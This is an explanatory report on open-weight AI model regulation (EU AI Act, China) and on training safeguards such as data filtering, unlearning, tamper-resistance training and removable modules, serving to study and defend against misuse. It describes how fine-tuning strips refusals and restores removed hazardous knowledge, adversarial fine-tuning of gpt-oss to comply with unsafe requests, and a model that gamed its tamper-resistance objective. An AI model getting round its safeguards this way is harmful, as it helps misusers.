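The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on open models, and it applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Uploading weights to a public repository such as Hugging Face counts as putting a model on the market. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as "general-purpose" if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. This definition covers almost every well-known language model.

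Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from the first two requirements. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely.

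Many open-weight models don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. The Commission says a developer can't limit use to research, charge for access or require large users to get a separate commercial licence. Kimi K3's licence would almost certainly fail because it makes large hosting businesses sign an agreement with Moonshot, while GLM-5.3's MIT licence would pass. Developers don't have to release their training data, so the Act requires less openness than the Open Source Initiative's definition.

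The exemption also disappears if a model has "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. With the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold if it uses more than about 111 billion weights for each token:

10²⁵ / (6 × 1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.11 × 10¹¹

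Training Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times as much computing as the threshold, while DeepSeek's V3 took a third of the threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the computing used suggests.

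Protecting weights from theft makes little sense once they are public. The EU's voluntary code of practice partly reflects this by exempting a developer from the security measures if someone has already published the weights of a more capable model.

#### Who is responsible after someone changes a model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a large model will reach that limit. For Llama 3.1 405B, it is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning all the model's weights on ten million tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × 10⁷, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁹, less than a millionth of the original training.

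This spares small companies much paperwork, but it also means someone who strips a model's refusals does not take on a developer's duties. They remain subject to criminal law, and to the Act's separate rules if they use the model in a product. The original developer must still assess its own model's systemic risks, and since anyone can strip an open model's refusals cheaply, a serious assessment would include testing the model with its refusals removed. SB 1047 would have put similar pressure on developers through a duty of care and the threat of a lawsuit.

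#### Enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can request documents, run its own evaluations and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is a strong power over closed models, but withdrawing an open model only stops further official downloads and can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded, so the Act's protection there depends mostly on testing done before publication.

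### China

Chinese officials encourage open release. The State Council, China's cabinet, has directed the country to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", the House committees note, and state investment funds and subsidised computing help developers keep prices low despite heavy losses. In a July 2026 speech on AI, Xi Jinping called for more open source and openness. In the same speech he asked for risk awareness, "security and controllability", and better measures against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating the call for openness as the whole policy. He thinks Beijing wants both openness and security and has not decided how to balance them.

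China's rules mostly apply to services, not to weights. Its 2023 generative AI regulation covers companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not those that develop or use it without offering it to the public. A company that launches a public chatbot is responsible for illegal content, and if the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. A company that builds its chatbot on downloaded Qwen weights has these duties, just as Alibaba does for any service it offers itself. The regulation does not require a licence to publish weights on a foreign website.

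Chinese officials could still stop a release, by law or with a phone call. Webster concludes that they did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That is a reasonable inference, although they may not have examined the models closely. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already monitors the platforms needed to reach a large audience, and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks attacks on Chinese computers are more likely to prompt a crackdown. GLM-5.3, released the same month as his article, made that worry more pressing.

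China's armed forces are also interested in downloadable models. According to IANS, a military tender in July required a cyber training facility to use DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The government could supply the military privately, so military needs would not stop it from keeping the best weights from the public.

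The draft export controls that China announced in October have a precedent. In 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to the technologies that companies need permission to export. A similar rule for model weights would have a wider effect. Developers can't put a file on the open internet for Chinese users alone, so any export limit on weights would in practice forbid their public release, even within China. In late November, the House committees still described such limits as something China had reportedly considered.

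### The rules side by side

| Jurisdiction | Duty | Threshold | Treatment of open weights | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal review | Voluntary testing before release | State-of-the-art hacking ability | Reportedly exempt | In use, text unpublished |
| California, SB 53 | Release report and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework and risk assessments | 10²⁶ operations; $500m revenue for large developers | Same as closed models | In force since January 2026 |
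| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, with 72 hours to report incidents | Similar to SB 53 | Same as closed models | Takes effect January 2027 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary | About 10²³ operations | Exempt from documentation if the licence is free and open | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Also notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | No exemption | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
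| China | Content and security duties for public AI services | Service offered to the public in mainland China | No general licence to publish; state support | In force; export controls in draft since October |

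## Training methods that build safety into the weights

The developer of an open model can't monitor its users or withdraw the model, and anyone can cheaply train away its refusals. But the developer does control what knowledge the model contains at release. A model that never learned how to make a virus more transmissible can reveal less than one trained to withhold that information. The technical case for responsible open development is that publishing weights is safer if they lack dangerous knowledge and that knowledge is hard to put back.

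Researchers have tried filtering dangerous material out of the training data, removing dangerous knowledge after training, training models to resist tampering, and confining dangerous knowledge to parts of the model that a developer can delete. Filtering the data has the best evidence, mostly from biology. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make this so difficult that few people manage it.

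### Filtering the training data

The most thorough test of filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of text, and filtered the text for some of them. They didn't work with real weapons knowledge. Instead they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on neighbouring expert topics, such as how researchers modify viruses. Their filter had three steps:

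1. A language model went through 24,453 documents on these topics and listed their key terms.
2. A simple program searched every training document for the terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier read the flagged documents and discarded those it judged to be about the unwanted topics.

The full filter takes little computing because most documents only need a word search. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training. For the first 500 billion tokens, though, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. They used the classifier only in the last stage of training one version, where it cut the share removed from about 9% to 5%.

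The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On the hardest version of the biology test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The researchers built that version because a model could score 46% on the original by always picking the longest answer.

They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. This took 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a small batch of text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected only after training, which usually give way within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either. If it did, a hospital that adapts a model to its own records could remove the safeguard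 by accident.

A determined attacker could readily run ten thousand steps. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 if a chip rents for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. They think getting the training text is harder. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and someone assembling real weapons data would need rarer expertise.

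However, only one person has to do this work if they then share the result. Casper and colleagues note that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Stripping refusals is easy, though, and few of the hobbyists who do it would spend months collecting data on pathogens. A government or a well-funded terrorist group might, but it would have little reason to publish the restored model.

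O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology by training them on scientific papers that another model had rewritten to include errors. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect the rewritten papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

#### Filtering words instead of documents

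Filtering out whole documents discards a lot of harmless text and misses short dangerous passages in documents mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the unwanted subject and tried to preserve the closely related subject of biology. A classifier labelled each token using the words on both sides, so it could tell a virus in a patient from one in a computer. In the most effective version, they replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder and didn't train the model to predict them.

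The researchers measured the effect by how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this was about one 7,000th of the computing they had used. When they filtered whole documents instead of individual tokens, it was only about one 30th. The model also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while its biology score fell slightly. Errors in the labels made filtering less effective. The researchers could compensate by having the classifier flag more tokens, but this also removed more harmless text.

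Rathi and Radford found that the kind of filtering affects how well a model ignorant of a subject learns to refuse questions about it. After refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Filtering works less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Some models that other researchers trained on data without toxic text were easier to trick into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs precise facts to answer a question about virology, and these come from a small share of its training documents, but it doesn't need such facts to be insulting or to go along with a harmful request.

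### Unlearning

Filtering has to happen before training, and retraining a model is expensive. Unlearning instead tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. The developer fine-tunes the model on two sets of text, one on the subject it should forget and one on subjects it should still handle well. RMU, a widely used method, pushes the model's internal activity on the forbidden subject towards a random pattern while keeping its activity on the other text the same. Maximum entropy trains the model to give every possible next word equal probability when the forbidden subject comes up. Circuit breaking makes the model's internal activity on the forbidden subject as different as possible from what it was before.

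These methods take little compute and appear to work until someone retrains the model. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied several of them to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on each version, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions each version answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%. LLMU is another unlearning method, and TAR is the paper's own.

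| Safeguard | General knowledge, before attack | Biosecurity, before attack | Biosecurity, average after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 65.8% |
| LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

RMU lowered the biosecurity score by 39.3 points, and the attacks restored 33.7 of them, or 86%.

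The knowledge comes back so quickly because unlearning mostly hides it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research finding that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. An attacker only has to remove the wrapper, which takes far less data than teaching the subject. O'Brien and colleagues' own experiment with Wikipedia articles supports this. It quickly undid circuit breaking even though the articles had nothing to do with the forbidden biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

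This problem seems to get worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford compared how much medical text it took to bring each model back to normal. At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed about a thirteenth as much text as the token-filtered model, and the gap had grown with model size.

### Training a model to resist tampering

TAR, which stands for Tampering Attack Resistance, starts with an unlearned model and tries to make the unlearning last. Tamirisa and colleagues simulate attacks during training and adjust the model until they stop working:

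1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method.
2. Make a copy of the model and fine-tune it for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how much the copy has recovered, and adjust the original so that the same attack would recover less.
4. Adjust the original to preserve its general ability too.
5. Repeat 750 times with a variety of attacks.

In mathematical terms, they look for the weights θ that minimise

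λₜ · E[ Lₜ(attack(θ), Dₜ) ] + λᵣ · Lᵣ(θ, Dᵣ)

The left half measures resistance to tampering. attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack, and Dₜ is a set of texts on the forbidden subject. The loss Lₜ is low when the attacked copy is still bad at the subject. E means the average over the simulated attacks, so resisting only one of them isn't enough.

The right half is about staying useful. Dᵣ is a set of harmless texts, and Lᵣ is low when the model still handles them well. The two λs set how much each half counts. For biosecurity, the researchers gave resistance four times the weight of usefulness. They calculated Lᵣ as the average, over harmless texts *x*, of

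prediction error on *x* + ‖h(θ, *x*) − h(θ₀, *x*)‖²

where h is the model's internal activity while it reads *x*, and θ₀ is the model before this stage of training. The squared term penalises the new model for processing harmless text differently from the old one.

The choice of Lₜ was crucial. When the researchers rewarded the model for making the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible, it learned to produce enormous errors in the attack's first few steps, after which the attacker recovered easily. They had more success rewarding high entropy, which means that the attacked copy spreads its guesses evenly and so predicts nothing useful. The model then learned to resist the simulated attack throughout.

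In their tests, TAR kept the average score after an attack to 35% in biosecurity, 27% in chemical security and 29% in cybersecurity. But it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points, and some attacks unlike those in training still worked. TAR was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting hazardous knowledge. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time against a TAR model, compared with 73% against the ordinary one.

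#### Later tests of durability

Two other studies found that TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning and made the model's writing less fluent, which is partly why O'Brien and colleagues later left it out of their comparison.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. It tried nine kinds of attack, each with 40 different settings, on 21 open models, five of which had published defences. It scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general knowledge test, since a compliant model that has lost its abilities isn't much use to a criminal.

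Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The published TAR model's worst score was 0.12 below that of the undefended version. But TAR had cut the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack, so few people would choose to use it. Some of that drop came from not following the answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none held up against the full set of attacks. A few helped against a much weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the data was harmful. For example, adjusting the settings of one defence, Booster, lowered one model's score after that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore protect a business that fine-tunes a model on data containing a few bad examples, but they won't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguard.

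These results are a good reason to distrust defences that only their inventors have tested. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that researchers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences last several hundred. The results don't quite refute TAR, because Hossain and colleagues tested refusals, and TAR's best results were on knowledge. They don't count against filtered models either, because the study didn't cover them. But O'Brien and colleagues also attacked their own filtered models, and they warn that other attacks might work better.

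*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) scales up the attacks that the model faces during training. This is worth trying because TAR trained models against 64-step attacks, and those models then had to resist much longer ones. But the extra training won't help much if the model loses half its general ability in the process.

### Confining knowledge to removable parts

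Filtering also removes knowledge that some people need. A vaccine laboratory might want a model with knowledge of virology, but the public version shouldn't have the most dangerous parts of it. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer who wants both versions has to train two models.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a way around this in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, each piece of text can adjust every weight in the model. With gradient routing, the developer labels the text and uses the labels to decide which weights each piece may adjust. If virology papers mostly adjust one small region of the model, most of the model's virology knowledge ends up there, and the developer can delete that region after training.

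*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared several versions of the method by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The original version wasted a lot of computing, since its fully trained model was only about as good as a model 20% of the way through training on filtered data. The paper's own version, selective gradient masking, directly blocks adjustments to particular weights. It removed biology with less damage to the rest of the model than the other versions did.

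#### AE Studio and Anthropic's modular models

In July 2026 the research company AE Studio and Anthropic published a method called GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. The output of each layer is then

core(*h*) + m₁ · module₁(*h*) + m₂ · module₂(*h*) + …

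where *h* is the layer's input and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. Training works like this:

- When the text is about virology, the core and the virology module process it together. The module always learns from it, but the core learns only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
- When the text is general, the core always learns from it. Now and then a random module is switched on too, so that the core works equally well with or without it.
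- After training, the developer deletes whichever modules a user shouldn't have.

The main experiment used models with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented a company's private code. Deleting a module had almost the same effect as never training on its subject, and general performance stayed close to normal. One training run produced five versions of the model, while filtering would have taken five runs. The modules also work together, so four of them allow 16 combinations.

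GRAM's most useful advantage may be that it tolerates missing labels, since nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. The researchers tested this by removing the labels from half the data. On the deleted subjects, the filtered model matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. Apparently, once a module has begun to specialise in virology, it also picks up most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

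The remaining score of 60 per cent may partly reflect knowledge of English, which a model needs in order to predict virology papers but can learn from any text. Roland and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the score in small models. It would also explain why the score fell as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But the researchers add that the score only compares a model with an ordinary one of the same size. In absolute terms, their larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones.

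They also tried to restore the deleted subjects by fine-tuning, and GRAM resisted about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. But the attack used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, and Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would recover some of the knowledge. The test therefore doesn't establish that GRAM is as durable as the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

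A developer could use GRAM to publish a model without its dangerous modules and offer the full version to vetted laboratories through a closed service. The developer would have to delete the modules from the published files, because anyone who downloaded a disabled module could turn it back on. A developer who wants only a public version has less reason to use GRAM, since filtering is simpler and would probably work as well if the labels were good.

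A simpler way to get both versions is to train a model on filtered data, freeze it, and train a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. This method did about as well as GRAM in the main experiment, but worse when several adapters were on at once or when labels were missing.

In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, Dario Amodei mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, but the company hasn't used GRAM in its own products. Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

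*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Several leading open models, including DeepSeek's V3, work this way. The researchers start with a model that already has hazardous knowledge and add experts that they can later remove. Hazardous text can adjust only the new experts. General text can adjust only the old ones, and the new ones are switched off during this training, so the hazardous knowledge in the old experts should fade. This would be much cheaper than GRAM because a developer wouldn't have to train a model from scratch. But the method has to remove knowledge from weights that already contain it, which unlearning has usually failed to do. The long fine-tuning attacks used on filtered models would therefore be an important test.

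### What users can put back

A model can use information it never learned if the user puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each question with the paper's abstract. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to them prevented this, because it interferes with how a model processes text on the subject, including text the user supplies. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the abstracts.

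They argue that this matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper could simply read it. That is true of a trained biologist, but a beginner might not understand the paper, and a model that can explain it would be a real help. On the other hand, these questions were easy for anyone who had the abstract. Working out why an experiment has failed is much harder, and papers often leave out the practical details. A filtered model with a search engine is therefore probably less dangerous than one that learned the subject in training, but nobody has measured by how much.

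The same weakness means filtering hinders legitimate users less. A vaccine laboratory could download a filtered model and give it the laboratory's own papers to work from.

Combining these methods makes sense because each fails in a different way. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. AISI thinks that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several together could reduce the risk meaningfully.

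### Hacking and programming

Filtering training data probably works less well for hacking than for dangerous biology, which comes from a fairly small number of papers that most people will never miss. Writing good software and writing an exploit both require understanding how programs use memory, how computers communicate and what happens when a program gets unexpected input. A developer could filter out every published exploit and still produce a model that can work out new ones, particularly if its later training included a lot of practice at finding and fixing bugs. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

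The good results for cybersecurity don't show otherwise. Tamirisa and colleagues lowered their model's score to near chance on multiple-choice questions. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers, while the core learned from a large collection of ordinary code. They then measured how well the model predicted the text of such papers. Neither team tested whether its model could still break into a computer system, so these results are weak evidence of how a filtered version of GLM-5.3 would do on ExploitBench.

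Developers also have less reason to try, because so many of their customers are programmers. So for now, these methods can do more against biological attacks than against the kind of hacking that has already reached South Korea's banks.

### From small models to large ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those people want to restrict. O'Brien and colleagues used about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train each of their models, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. DeepSeek's V3 took about 145 times as many, and Llama 3.1 405B nearly 1,700 times as many. The models in *Deep Ignorance* also weren't chatbots or agents, and even the unfiltered one got only about half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right.

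Filtering may work better in large models. Rathi and Radford found that its effect grew steadily with model size, as did Roland and colleagues. But larger models also learn more from each example, so the few dangerous documents that a filter misses could teach them more. Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models will need stricter filtering. They also point to evidence that models can infer facts that no single training document states, which would let a large model piece together some of what the developer removed. Frontier models also learn from text in many languages, so a filter based on a list of English terms would miss a paper in Russian.

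Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering proved ineffective in a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. It's hard to say why, because developers rarely reveal how much data they filtered or how. The subject may have been too narrow, the filter may have been too weak, or the method may not work in models of that size.

A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long, expensive training run, and would then have to train the model again or fall back on unlearning. Testing the filter on a series of smaller models first would reduce this risk, but only if the trend across those models continues at full size.

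## Testing and staged release before weights are published

Safeguards built into a model's weights can fail, and once the weights are published, the developer can do little more than issue warnings and corrected versions. Until then, it can still retrain the model, sell it as an online service or abandon it. Before publishing, a careful developer therefore completes any testing or staged release that might change its plans.

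| Step | Decision it informs | What the developer can still do if it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Set risk thresholds before training | Which test results would stop publication | Change the training plan |
| Test the model as a determined misuser could modify it | Whether the weights are safe enough to publish | Retrain, sell access only, or abandon the model |
| Have outsiders review the tests | Whether to trust the developer's own results | Repeat the tests or postpone publication |
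| Give vetted users early access | When to publish, and what defenders should fix first | Extend early access or cancel publication |
| Publish with documentation | How hosts and users should run the model | Issue a corrected version, which people may ignore |
| Watch for misuse | What to change in the next release | Warn likely victims and ask hosts to drop the model |

Developers have to set the thresholds for release before testing begins, because a developer that has spent $100 million on a model will be tempted to accept whatever results it gets. Early users should work with the model on the developer's servers. If they receive the weights, one careless partner can let them become public before the staged release is complete, much as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

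Outside review often comes too late to affect a developer's decision to publish a model's weights. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the release of that model's weights. These reports still help people decide whether to use a model.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Developers of open models used to report mainly how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Those refusal rates are a poor guide to how the model will behave after someone trains the refusals away. OpenAI therefore tested gpt-oss by fine-tuning it for harmful uses before publishing it in August 2025.

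OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. For biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

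Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. They first rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on a general science test.

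For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to search the web while it worked and gave it several sets of specialist questions. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, so OpenAI had another of its models, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, OpenAI used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

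They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High". In biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it.

In OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. It couldn't match experts at debugging protocols. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, ran four more tests, on which gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above R1 with web access.

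The hacking training improved the model's results on professional-level challenges only slightly, by less than the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. Most failures had little to do with hacking and happened because the model misjudged time limits, misused its tools or gave up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Someone searching downloaded source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

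OpenAI published the weights after its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" even after this training. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

Scoring below the refusal-free o3 helps to show that gpt-oss was below OpenAI's threshold, but it doesn't show that gpt-oss added no risk, because the public didn't have access to that version of o3. The evidence on added risk comes from the comparison with open models, which Wallace and colleagues tested without fine-tuning. Those models would probably have scored higher with the same fine-tuning as gpt-oss, so the comparison may exaggerate how much risk gpt-oss added. On the other hand, a real attacker might have better data or tools than the researchers used, and most of the biology tests used harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous ones.

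In the study, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half when training gpt-oss and made no such cut for o4-mini. This is poor evidence against the stricter filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the material on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing it.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI used its own framework and made the release decision without external oversight. This is slightly too harsh, since SecureBio took part in the testing, but no outsider could have stopped the release. The paper adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

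### Why the 2025 result no longer reassures

The models in this study are now old. A year later, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on one of AISI's simulated networks, and Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is only six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Developers have spent that year fixing the weaknesses that held gpt-oss back, such as poor tool use and giving up on long tasks.

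Applying OpenAI's threshold today would also lead to a different decision. In February 2026 the company began treating GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, as a precaution. AISI later found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as that model on narrow hacking tasks, so a developer that applied OpenAI's standard to GLM-5.2 might well have kept the weights private.

GLM-5.3 is also a reason not to rely on the finding that extra training barely improves hacking. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company used the same base model as for GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, and the number of attack-development tasks completed in six hours rose from 39 to 130. Z.ai has far more skill and probably more computing power than most criminals. But anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2 in June already had a model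 that could become much better at writing exploits with enough training, which testing it only as released would not have shown.

The method is still sound, and developers could repeat it with more computing power, better tools and current models for comparison. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might eventually reach "High", and said developers should consider total risk as well as the risk each release adds.

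### Z.ai's two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights before. The delay does seem to have been new, though Wagner may not be neutral, since Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai.

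The model card says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that reinforcement learning also made it much better at exploiting them. With a threshold set before training, Z.ai might have caught the increase earlier.

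Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these three kinds of safeguard, only the trained refusals were part of the model that people could download.

During the delay, selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and six security companies or teams, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, among the testers. Ordinary customers apparently had some access too, since *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions from $18 a month. Z.ai had reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users, which would explain how customers could have access while testing was restricted to selected partners.

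Z.ai announced the release of GLM-5.3's weights on the evening of 28 August, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). *GLM-5.3*, a post by the Italian technology company noze, dates the files to 25 August. The full model has 753 billion weights and is released under its own licence. A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, has about 320 billion weights and uses the standard MIT licence.

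*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Flash's weights as already public while the full model's were still to come, so Flash seems to have avoided much of the delay. This is a problem for Z.ai's safety case, since Flash was the version that built a reliable attack on Chrome for about $20 in Anthropic's tests. A staged release has to cover a model's smaller versions too, particularly because more people can run them.

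### What a delay achieves when publication is certain

Z.ai announced the release date before it had finished its assessment, and the model card gives no results from those two weeks. Nobody outside the company can tell whether any result would have stopped publication. Even if no result would have, the delay could help by giving the company time to improve the safeguards in the weights or giving defenders time to fix flaws.

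There is little sign that the delay improved Z.ai's safeguards enough to matter, since Anthropic and Irregular both found them weak. The safeguards might have been even weaker without the delay, but Z.ai has published no before-and-after comparison.

The case for giving defenders a head start is better. Z.ai and its partners reported 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. Axios says more than 1,000 of these were of critical or high severity, while ChinaTechNews says medium to high. By comparison, Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws, and had months to find them.

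Since a flaw stays open until users install a fix, the share of discoverable flaws that a head start closes is roughly

share found × share of those fixed × share of fixes installed

If partners find 60% of the flaws, vendors fix half of those in time and users install half of the fixes, the head start closes only 15% of the flaws. These numbers are illustrative, but a two-week head start is short. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives vendors 90 days before it publishes the details. Waiting three months would give defenders more time to find flaws, fix them and install the fixes, but the developer would lose sales and a competitor might publish first.

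The risk that someone else will publish an equivalent model first has existed since staged release began. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months to watch for misuse before releasing the largest. Two graduate students had trained and published a copy of the largest version by August, more than two months before OpenAI did. The delay still let OpenAI see how people used the smaller versions, but it controlled access to the full model for less time than planned.

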